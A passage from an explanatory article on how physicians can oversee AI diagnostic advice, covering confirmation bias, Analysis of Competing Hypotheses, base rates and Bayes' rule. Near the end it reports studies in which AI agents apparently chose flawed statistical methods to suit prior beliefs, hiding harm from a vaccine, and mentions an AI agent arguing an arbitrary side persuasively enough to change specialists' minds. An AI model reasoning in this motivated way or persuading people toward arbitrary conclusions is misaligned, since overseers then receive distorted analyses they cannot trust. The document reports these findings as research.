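The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was right or wrong. The ranked list did not significantly improve on working without AI, and radiologists who saw it followed wrong top answers more than twice as often as those who saw the reasoning. Length does not explain this, because the lists and the reasoning were similarly long (209 and 189 words on average).

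Changing the output format also changed GPT-4's answers and how often they were right. It was right in 75% of cases when it gave a single diagnosis and in 80% when it reasoned step by step. When it listed five diagnoses, its top answer was right in 65% of cases, and the list included the right diagnosis in 80%. Part of the 12.2-point gain therefore came from better advice rather than from how the radiologists responded to the format.

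The figures for following wrong answers have a related weakness, because they come from seven cases for the list and four for the reasoning, and the wrong answers in the seven may have been more tempting. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. It was never third, fourth or fifth in the 20 cases, so those entries only gave the radiologists more to read.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for these differences in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, the reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage disappeared, with 96% correct for the list and 94% for the reasoning. But judging by the percentages and group sizes, only eight cases qualified for this second check, and scores that high suggest that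 the AI was right in nearly all of them. The check therefore shows that a ranked list does no harm when its top answer is right, but it leaves open what the list does when that answer is wrong.

A list of five might make people less critical because it seems complete. Spitzer and colleagues point to older research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. In that research, a longer list of causes created a stronger illusion that nothing was missing. The ranking could also be responsible, since the radiologists mostly followed the first entry. Removing the ranking may not be enough, because people in the experiment by Shi and colleagues often missed the right answer among several unranked candidates.

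### When the AI's reasoning helps

The value of showing the AI's reasoning varies with the task, so the radiologists' results don't mean it should always be shown. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. The AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly. When it was wrong, students who saw only its answer found the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for students who also saw its explanation. Those who saw the explanation also agreed with correct answers more often (89% against 62.5%), and they scored 72.5% overall, higher than the AI's 60%.

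This is a large improvement, but the students still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, explanations had no significant benefit. Students who saw explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option, though this difference could be due to chance. The type of task may not be the only reason the two experiments had different results, because they also used different AI models and only 20 students saw each format.

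Unlike a logic question, a patient's case does not contain everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. The AI's reasoning for pneumonia could be sound at every step and still omit the knee operation. The merged list lets the physician check how the reasoning deals with other explanations, such as a clot.

The software could therefore show her the merged list first, in alphabetical order, and hold back the AI's preferred diagnosis and reasoning until she has filled in the right-hand column. Nobody has tested this delay, and it means she works without the AI's ranking, which is useful when the AI is accurate. Spitzer and colleagues expect ranked lists to become more suitable as models improve. A hospital could try both versions and compare how often its physicians follow a top answer that later proves wrong.

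## Looking for evidence against the leading answer

The physician with the chest-pain patient now has a list of explanations and, for each, a finding that would help separate it from the others. She still has to look for those findings, and confirmation bias may lead her to look for the wrong ones. Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give that evidence more weight than the rest. It can also mean keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. A physician who favours pneumonia might listen for crackles in the lungs and order a blood test for infection, but never look at the patient's legs.

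An AI reasoner can make this worse by giving the physician both a leading answer and findings that support it. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### How much a finding should change her mind

A finding has diagnostic value if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. For a clot versus pneumonia, it is the share of clot patients who have the finding divided by the share of pneumonia patients who have it. Multiplying the previous odds of a clot versus pneumonia by this ratio gives the new odds.

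Suppose 1,100 breathless patients have either a clot or pneumonia, and 100 of them have a clot, so the odds of a clot are 1 to 10. Half of each group has pain that gets sharper when they breathe in, while 30% of the clot patients and 3% of the pneumonia patients have a swollen leg. These numbers are invented.

| Patients | With a clot | With pneumonia | Odds of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
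| With pain on breathing in | 50 | 500 | 1 to 10 |
| With a swollen leg | 30 | 30 | Even |
| Without a swollen leg | 70 | 970 | About 1 to 14 |

The AI was right that the pain fits pneumonia, but the pain fits a clot equally well, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The swollen leg has a ratio of 10 (30% divided by 3%), which is enough to make the two explanations equally likely.

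A normal leg is much less informative. Its ratio is 0.72 (70% divided by 97%), so the odds of a clot only fall from 1 to 10 to about 1 to 14. A physician who ruled out a clot because the leg looked normal would miss 70 of the 100 clots. To rule one out, she needs a test that is nearly always positive when there is a clot. If a CT scan found 95% of clots and gave a false positive in 5% of pneumonia patients, 5 clot patients and 950 pneumonia patients would have normal scans, so the odds of a clot after a normal scan would be 1 to 190.

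She can multiply the ratios of several findings only if, within each disease, one finding doesn't make another more likely. A swollen leg and a sore calf often come from the same clot, so counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long trained their staff to resist confirmation bias. Their best-known tool is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, explained in a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, first published in 1999. Structured methods of this kind spread after the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which people blamed partly on intelligence failures. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give the eight steps of ACH:

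1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, and score how well each item fits each explanation, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not separate the explanations.
5. Add up only the negative scores. The explanation with the least against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on how one reads a few critical items.
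7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future observations to watch for.

Here is how the physician might fill in the table if she found a swollen leg:

| Evidence | Pneumonia | Clot | Strained muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain on breathing in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slight fever | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Shadow on the X-ray | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Knee operation three weeks ago | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Swollen leg | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−1** | **0** | **−4** |

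Step 4 removes the first row, because the pain fits all three explanations. The clot then ranks first, with no evidence against it. To fill in the table, she also had to consider whether the fever and the shadow would appear if the AI were wrong, and she would have expected both to some degree with a clot.

### What happened when people used it

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took their organisation's half-day ACH course and then used the method. The others worked however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. From these figures, the researchers calculated a 46% chance that the man belonged to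 the third tribe, the most likely of the four.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so the two papers count as one experiment.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Match between rated and actual usefulness of evidence (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
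| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The analysts who used ACH did slightly worse on the first two measures, but both differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that ACH improves accuracy, and only weak evidence that it does harm. Chance is very unlikely to explain the differences in the next two rows. ACH helped analysts recognise useful evidence, but those who used it mostly ignored the base rates. This was a serious omission, because the man's characteristics alone fit the smallest tribe best.

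Among analysts working without ACH, those who were better at recognising useful evidence also gave more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that scoring the evidence one row at a time may distract people from combining it to assess each explanation.

One objection is that most of the analysts did not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, as their training required, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore measured the effect of teaching ACH, not the effect of following it exactly. A hospital should care more about the effect of teaching it, since its physicians probably wouldn't follow it exactly either.

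A stronger objection is that the task gave ACH little to correct. The analysts received all four explanations, so they did not have to think of any, and nobody had suggested a favourite for them to defend. An overseer reading an AI's diagnosis has been given a favourite and may have to think of the alternatives. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) came closer to this situation by presenting evidence in stages, with the early evidence favouring one explanation. Participants then gave more weight to later evidence that agreed with that explanation. ACH reduced this bias only in people without experience of analysis, partly because the experienced ones were less biased to begin with. The study had just 24 participants, so the result is fragile.

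Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a larger test with evidence of mixed quality, which is closer to real investigations. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online, not analysts. Each read six cases about a graffiti suspect and judged whether he was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check and two informants of varying reliability. Those assigned to ACH got only brief instructions, and they were no better than the other participants at giving probabilities that added up to 100% or at revising them as much as the evidence justified.

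Three pairs of cases were mirror images, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way, so a consistent judge would give mirror-image answers. The average inconsistency was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report they considered no better than a coin toss had about a third of the effect of one they considered certain.

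In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Trained analysts may also need less protection than ACH is meant to provide. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems without being told to use any method, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone.

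### Why counting contradictions gives the wrong answer

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation depends on how common it is and how well it predicts all the findings. The physician can calculate it by adding the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, which statisticians call the weight of evidence, to the logarithm of the starting odds. In base 10, the swollen leg adds 1 to the case for a clot and the pain on breathing in adds 0. A normal leg would have subtracted about 0.14.

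ACH also adds up scores, but it leaves out the starting odds and any evidence in an explanation's favour, and it scores each remaining piece of evidence −1 or −2. Without the swollen leg, pneumonia and a clot would tie at zero in the physician's table, even if clots were ten times rarer. The knee operation, which the AI overlooked, should raise her suspicion of a clot, but it doesn't affect any of the totals.

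A careful user could partly fix this by scoring the operation −1 for pneumonia, because recent surgery is less common in patients with pneumonia than in those with clots. But ACH does not define "consistent", and many people would call surgery neutral. Britain's defence intelligence handbook gives clearer guidance, which is to judge how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. That is the right thing to judge, but the handbook then adds these judgments together when it should multiply them.

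Mandel and colleagues describe an explanation with four highly consistent findings and one highly inconsistent one. ACH ranks it below an explanation with almost nothing in its favour and one mildly inconsistent finding. They suspect that this ranking rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single inconsistent finding seldom disproves a diagnosis in the way that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white.

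The coarse scores can also reverse a ranking. Suppose three physicians agree that five findings count weakly against pneumonia and three count more strongly against a clot. All three physicians give pneumonia a total of −5. For the clot, the first scores all three findings −2, the second scores two −2 and one −1, and the third scores all three −1. The clot's totals are −6, −5 and −3, so it ranks second, ties with pneumonia, or ranks first, although the physicians disagree only about where "inconsistent" becomes "highly inconsistent".

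Defenders of ACH reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Its table records the reasoning, so a manager can audit it and colleagues can see exactly where they disagree. This is a reasonable aim, and a hospital would benefit from such a record after a missed diagnosis, but the record must match the decision. Dhami and colleagues found that the final conclusion matched the table for only 16 of the 25 analysts who used ACH, whereas all 16 of the other analysts whose work allowed a comparison were consistent. They also note that there is little evidence that ACH helps groups work together.

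The physician could keep the table and drop the total. Comparing each finding with each explanation improved people's sense of which evidence mattered, and the harm seems to come mostly from how ACH combines the scores. She might also give each explanation its own row, as in the merged list of diagnoses. In an experiment with 161 university students and staff, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the explanations were in rows than when they were in columns.

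If the physician writes down probabilities, the software should scale them to add up to 100%. In the tribe experiment, dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their sum would have cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.13. This takes the physician no time, but it works only if no two explanations can be true together, so the list would need a separate entry for having both pneumonia and a clot.

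### An AI that gives evidence but no answer

The AI could also present the evidence on both sides itself. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The system points out the most likely explanations and gives evidence for and against any that the user wants to explore, but it does not recommend one. In the chest-pain case, the physician might select "clot" and see the operation listed as evidence for it and the lack of leg swelling as evidence against it.

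Miller argues that people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it and barely read the explanation. He thinks his approach suits important, fairly infrequent decisions, where people have time to explore. His approach goes further than having the physician judge first, because she never sees the AI's preferred answer.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public. Each person judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. The system showed the weight of evidence for each feature of the house, such as its age or location, as a positive or negative score.

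The AI was wrong about half of the houses. In those cases, people who saw its answer agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw only the evidence for each price. When the AI was right, people who saw its answer disagreed with it 18% of the time, compared with 24% for the evidence-only group. Overall, the evidence-only group gave better probabilities and took no longer.

This trade is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough. Withholding the answer prevented about 21 wrong agreements per hundred AI errors, but it lost about 7 right agreements per hundred correct answers. If those rates held elsewhere, the losses would outnumber the gains whenever the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided an AI error then found the right answer. With a 90% accurate AI, people's accuracy would fall by at least about four percentage points.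 A hospital might still accept this for chest pain, where missing a clot does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

Le and colleagues also found a failure they call "deceptive evidence". For one house, the AI's evidence strongly favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Hiding the AI's answer did not help here, because the evidence came from the same mistaken model.

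*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. Its 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. The scores below are average squared errors, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
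|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, shown at once | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The version in the last row is closest to Miller's proposal, because people chose when to see the evidence. It had the worst score, but all the differences in the table could be due to chance. Only 63% of the people in that group opened the evidence for every individual. They took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people working alone.

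The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence without making people ask for it, so the fairest comparison is with Kornowicz's second row. Evidence alone beat a recommendation with evidence by 0.016 in Kornowicz's experiment and by about 0.02 in Le's, where the difference was statistically significant. Kornowicz designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed one this small. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their experiment can't show whether the evidence was better than no help. The results so far suggest that displaying the evidence for both sides may help slightly, but that many people won't look at it if it's hidden behind buttons.

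Both experiments used lay people, and professionals may respond differently. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support on people trained to make urgent, life-saving medical decisions. A summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their accuracy, but a summary with a recommendation did. The paper suggests that a recommendation can challenge someone who has already made up their mind, whereas a neutral summary lets them pick out the facts that support their first idea. If so, withholding the AI's recommendation could sometimes allow confirmation bias to persist. The study tested only one kind of summary, which did not set out the case for and against each option.

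An experiment should also check whether people have become better at telling cases apart or only readier to give a particular answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs, with and without recommendations, among 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a text. It measured how well people detected themes separately from how ready they were to report one. Similarly, a physician who becomes readier to suspect a clot will find more clots and order more unnecessary scans, but she may be no better at telling the two diseases apart.

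### Who should argue the other side

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the favoured answer. The hospital could give this job to the AI that proposed the answer, to another AI or to a person.

Asking the same AI to criticise its own answer takes the fewest resources. But if it does so in the same conversation, its first answer remains in the context and may influence the criticism, just as GPT-4's lists tended to match the physician's when it had been given hers. A fresh session should reduce this problem, and a second call in a fresh context improved accuracy in experiments by Feng and colleagues, but it can still repeat a mistake built into the model.

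A second AI may make some different mistakes, but it will probably share others. In the study by Shi and colleagues, two models together had the right answer available less often than a model paired with people. A second AI also reads the same record, so it cannot discover a swollen leg that nobody has examined.

A colleague can examine the leg, but her time is expensive, and she may object half-heartedly if everyone knows she is only playing a part. The physician can also play that part herself. Dhami and colleagues recommend "consider the opposite", in which people imagine how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Earlier research found that this made people less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence. The technique is more specific than telling someone to keep an open mind, and it needs no extra staff.

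For most patients, it makes sense for an AI in a fresh session to search the record for contrary findings and for the physician to check them at the bedside. The hospital could reserve a colleague's time for cases where a wrong decision might kill the patient and the evidence remains unclear.

Any of these critics can produce token objections. A colleague who has to object to every diagnosis will soon write "consider other causes", and an AI will list rare diseases that nobody needs to investigate. The form should therefore ask for a specific finding and the explanation it favours, such as "knee operation three weeks ago, which makes a clot more likely", so that the physician has something to check.

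Persuasive false objections are more dangerous. In an experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, an AI agent argued for a side chosen by a coin flip and changed many specialists' minds. An AI could talk a physician out of a correct diagnosis in the same way. In *Confirmation bias*, showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

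When the AI is usually right, a critic that always objects can create more errors than it fixes. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If the objections overturn 30% of the wrong answers and only 4% of the correct ones, they fix 30 errors and create 36. At this accuracy, an objection must be nine times as likely to change the physician's mind when the AI is wrong as when it is right just to break even.

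An AI told to object will do so whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so its objection has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence against the diagnosis. The finding the AI cites may still be strong evidence, so she should check whether it is real and how much more common it is under the rival explanation than under the diagnosis. She should ignore how well the AI argues.

Objecting every time also causes fatigue. If nine in ten objections are to correct answers, physicians will learn to click past them all, including the one about the clot. The software could instead object only when a dangerous alternative diagnosis is still on the list, or when the physician has accepted the AI's answer very quickly and may be trusting it too much. Physicians may also accept an answer quickly because the case is easy, so the hospital would have to test whether speed is a useful sign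 of too much trust.

### Saying in advance what would change the decision

People can explain away almost any finding once they have seen it. A physician who is confident of pneumonia might put a slightly swollen leg down to the knee operation and move on. That could be correct, but she should have considered it before she looked. The following procedure makes her decide first what the result will mean:

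1. The physician names the leading explanation and the most dangerous rival still on the list.
2. An AI in a fresh session, without access to the first AI's reasoning, searches the record for findings that favour the rival and quotes them. Software checks that the quotations are real.
3. The physician chooses a further finding that would be much more common under one explanation than the other. She writes down what she will do if it is present and what she will do if it is absent.
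4. She looks for it and records the result.
5. She does what she wrote, or gives a reason based on the patient for doing something else.

In the chest-pain case, the search turns up the knee operation. The physician writes this plan: "If a leg is swollen, CT scan now. If not, a clot is still possible, so follow the hospital's rule for ruling one out." The second sentence keeps her from treating a normal leg as proof of pneumonia. She also cannot dismiss a swollen leg as an effect of the operation, because she knew about the operation when she wrote the plan.

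No trial has tested this procedure as a whole. Like the sealed first judgment, it is best kept at first for patients who could die from a missed diagnosis. The third step can sometimes save time. If the physician finds that she would order the scan whatever the leg looked like, she should order it without waiting to examine the leg.

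## Weighing how common each explanation is

In the earlier example, a swollen leg made a clot as likely as pneumonia, but only because the odds of a clot had started at 1 to 10. If they had started at 1 to 100, the same swelling would have raised them to 1 to 10, and pneumonia would still have been much more likely. The starting odds depend on the base rate, which is how common a condition is among similar patients before anyone looks at the evidence in this case. People often leave out the base rate, as most of the analysts who used ACH did.

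### The same flag in two hospitals

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease after a finding. In words, take all the patients who have the finding and work out what share of them have the disease. In symbols, with *D* for the disease and *F* for the finding:

P(*D* | *F*) = P(*F* | *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*F* | *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*F* | no *D*) × P(no *D*)]

P(*D*) is the base rate, and P(*F* | *D*) is the probability that a patient with the disease has the finding. The top of the fraction covers patients with both the finding and the disease. The bottom adds patients who have the finding without the disease.

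The rule is easier to follow in counts. Suppose an AI reads the records of 1,000 emergency patients and flags those who may have a pulmonary embolism. It flags 90% of the patients who have one (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The table compares a hospital where 2% of these patients have an embolism with one where 20% do. All the numbers are invented.

| | 2% have an embolism | 20% have an embolism |
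|---|---|---|
| Patients with an embolism | 20 | 200 |
| True alarms | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15.5% | 69% |
| Embolisms among unflagged patients | 2 of 884 | 20 of 740 |
| Correct answers overall | 90% | 90% |

In the first hospital, only 18 of the 116 flags are right, so the flag's positive predictive value is 15.5%. The AI works as well there as in the second hospital, but the first has 980 patients without an embolism, and the AI wrongly flags one in ten of them.

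A physician who hears that the AI is 90% accurate may think a flagged patient has a 90% chance of a clot. Von Felten and colleagues explain a similar mistake that is common with mammograms. If 1% of screened women have breast cancer and the test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Physicians asked for this figure often give the sensitivity instead.

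A hospital therefore cannot judge how far to trust a flag from the tool's published accuracy alone. If the maker tested the tool in a clinic where 20% of patients had embolisms, about 31% of its flags there would be false. In an emergency department with a 2% rate, about 84% would be false, even if the tool worked equally well in both places. The chance that an unflagged patient has an embolism would also differ, at about one in 440 in the emergency department and one in 37 in the clinic.

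Sensitivity and specificity can change between hospitals too. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict which antibiotics will work against a patient's infection. One model trained on Stanford's records scored 0.84 at Stanford but 0.74 at a hospital in North Carolina, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital should therefore count true and false alarms among its own patients before it relies on a flag.

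If the flag's sensitivity and specificity hold, it has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%), so it multiplies the odds of an embolism by nine. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes Fagan's nomogram, a chart physicians can use to do this calculation at the bedside. They draw a straight line from the starting probability through the likelihood ratio to reach the new probability.

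### Choosing the group to compare her with

Every base rate is the rate in some group, called the reference class, and every patient belongs to many groups, whose rates can differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out this problem in 1949. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates it with an insurer that asks clients only for their age. This insurer would calculate a different risk for the same man than an insurer that knew only his sex.

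The woman with chest pain belongs to several groups, including emergency patients, women in their fifties and people who had a knee operation three weeks ago. Suppose that 2% of all emergency patients have an embolism, but 10% of those with recent surgery do. The same flag would then mean a 15.5% chance of an embolism if the physician started from the rate for all emergency patients, and a 50% chance if she started from the rate for those with recent surgery.

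Philosophers have long argued over whether there is a single right reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people can instead choose a prediction method that is well calibrated on the groups they care about. For example, if a method is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it predicts have a 10% chance of a disease will turn out to have it. This advice is useful to hospitals because they can check calibration against past records, but can never check a single patient's "true" probability.

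A narrow class is usually better than a broad one if it contains enough past cases. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* samples that the antibiotic ciprofloxacin could treat ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% across hospital units, so a single figure for the whole hospital would have misled many of its doctors. But if a hospital has seen only 40 patients very like this one, and three had a clot, the estimate is 7.5% while the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

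The physician should choose a reference class defined by something relevant to the disease, such as recent surgery, before she sees the AI's answer. Otherwise she could pick whichever class supports the diagnosis she already prefers.

Two classes can also overlap without either containing the other, as "women in their fifties" and "patients with recent knee surgery" do. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) formally defines the conflict this way. The best class is the overlap, women in their fifties with recent knee surgery, if the hospital has enough of them on record. If it doesn't, the physician can do the calculation with each class. If both results lead to the same action, she doesn't need to choose between the classes. If they lead to different actions and the disease can kill, it is safer to act on the higher figure or order another test.

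### Counting the base rate only once

Using a base rate twice can be as harmful as ignoring it. One way to do this is to use the same fact both to choose the reference class and as further evidence. If the physician starts from the 10% rate among patients with recent surgery, she has already accounted for the knee operation and should not raise the odds for it again.

She can also count the base rate twice if the AI's answer already includes it. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a flagged patient a 15.5% chance of an embolism, and the physician lowers that figure because she remembers that only 2% of emergency patients have one. If she used Bayes' rule, she would multiply the AI's odds of 9 to 49 by the base-rate odds of 1 to 49 and get a probability of about 0.4% instead of 15.5%.

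The opposite problem arises when an AI's probability includes the base rate from somewhere else. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues correct for this by removing the base rate in the training data and putting in the local one:

local odds of disease = AI's odds × (odds from the local base rate ÷ odds from the training base rate)

For example, an AI trained where 20% of patients had embolisms might give a flagged patient a 69% chance of having one, or odds of 9 to 4. The training odds were 1 to 4, so dividing by them gives the flag's likelihood ratio, 9. Multiplying that by the local odds of 1 to 49 gives odds of 9 to 49, or a 15.5% chance, the same as in the table.

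This correction assumes that the two places differ only in the proportion of patients who have the disease, and that patients with it look the same in both places, as do patients without it. The team tested it by training models on three hospitals and applying them to a fourth. In the five comparisons where the base rates differed by at least three percentage points, the correction helped in four and reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 6.1 points to 3.7. These results slightly overstate the benefit, because the team used the fourth hospital's actual rate for the patients in the test, which a hospital using the correction would have to estimate from earlier patients.

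The correction does not work for a typical language model, because nobody knows what base rate is reflected in a statement such as "pneumonia, 95%". The physician can still use the findings that the model cites. The hospital can also measure the sensitivity and specificity of the model's warnings on past patients, as it would for any other flag.

### What language models do with base rates

Current models can do the arithmetic. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave several models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, problems much like the 1,000-patient example, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. The models were so close to perfect in early trials that Jhang dropped the planned tests of whether they neglect base rates. Small models did much worse when the figures came in the middle of a story. On four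 such problems, without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini was off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30.

Reasoning also made the difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which gave models a starting set of probabilities and then a series of experimental results. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities, even after ten or more results. When these models could also run code, they came close on problems that have no exact solution.

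The researchers supplied the base rate in these tests, but on a ward the AI often has to supply its own. The physician may not know what that rate is, or even that the AI has used one.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) showed how much this hidden starting belief can matter. Four AI agents analysed 20,000 invented health records and decided whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical each time, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely. The data contained a harmful effect, which Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found when the label was alcohol but usually missed when it was the vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same verdict under every label, though the label affected its conclusions in a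 similar task about election fraud.

Bayes' rule requires analysts to use prior knowledge, so a sensible analyst would want stronger evidence before blaming a vaccine than before blaming alcohol. But some of the agents also seemed to choose their methods to suit their beliefs. One flawed method adjusted for events that happened after the exposure, which hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred it in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. Yang then created data with no real effect, in which the same method made the exposure look harmful. With these data, Gemini and GLM-5.2 sometimes preferred it for alcohol and never for the vaccine. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and the reversal would be hard to explain by a fixed view about how to analyse each exposure.

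An overseer who asks such an agent what the data show may get an answer that mixes the data with the agent's prior belief. If she then applies her own prior, she counts prior belief twice. More specific instructions reduced the problem for GLM-5.2 but did not remove it. Its rate of finding harm from the vaccine rose from 12% to 46% when the task spelled out what to estimate and which events came after the exposure, but its rate for alcohol was 100% regardless of the instructions.

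Models can also be too certain about the evidence. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. After learning that one of them had performed surgery, the models changed their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and about as well as people had. But in at least 99% of trials they said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, whereas people allowed for some exceptions. In a diagnosis, if an AI assumes that a finding never occurs with a clot, seeing that finding reduces the probability of a clot to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Software that combines probabilities should therefore reject estimates of exactly 0% or 100%.

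### An AI that sees its own earlier estimate

Hospitals will often ask an AI to reassess a patient as new results arrive, with its earlier assessment still in the record. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom went on to need a ventilator. Every six hours, models estimated the risk that a patient would need one within the next 24 hours. The main results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B. When it could see its previous estimate, its new one was less accurate in 46% of assessments and more accurate in 30%.

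The earlier estimate probably added little information. It was only six hours old, and the model's record covered the past 24 hours, so much of the evidence behind the old estimate was still in the record and could be counted twice.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% moved the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The researchers had made up the earlier estimate, so nothing about the patient's condition justified any movement towards it. If it had been a real base rate, some movement would have been correct, and Bayes' rule would have required a larger shift unless the patient's data were very strong evidence.

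Instructions did not solve the problem. Telling the model to look at the current evidence first did not clearly change its accuracy, and warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong made it slightly less accurate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *CogBias* that instructions meant to reduce judgment biases, including base-rate neglect, made three older models about four points less accurate. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models in a courtroom game still departed from Bayes' rule when told to follow it.

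The intensive-care results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Zeng and Zhang tested eight open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are small by today's standards. Seeing the earlier estimate did more harm than good in all eight, but the tests with changed estimates and extra instructions used only Qwen3-8B. That model was also barely better than chance at the task itself, scoring about 0.54 where guessing would score 0.5.

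Models don't always stick to their first ideas. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that in searches for promising biological designs, models seemed to discard most of their prior beliefs as soon as the first results came in. A hospital therefore can't assume either that its AI gives too much weight to its earlier beliefs or that it gives too little. The simplest precaution is to have the AI reassess the patient in a fresh session, using only the record, without the old estimate.

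### When the AI learned from unusual patients

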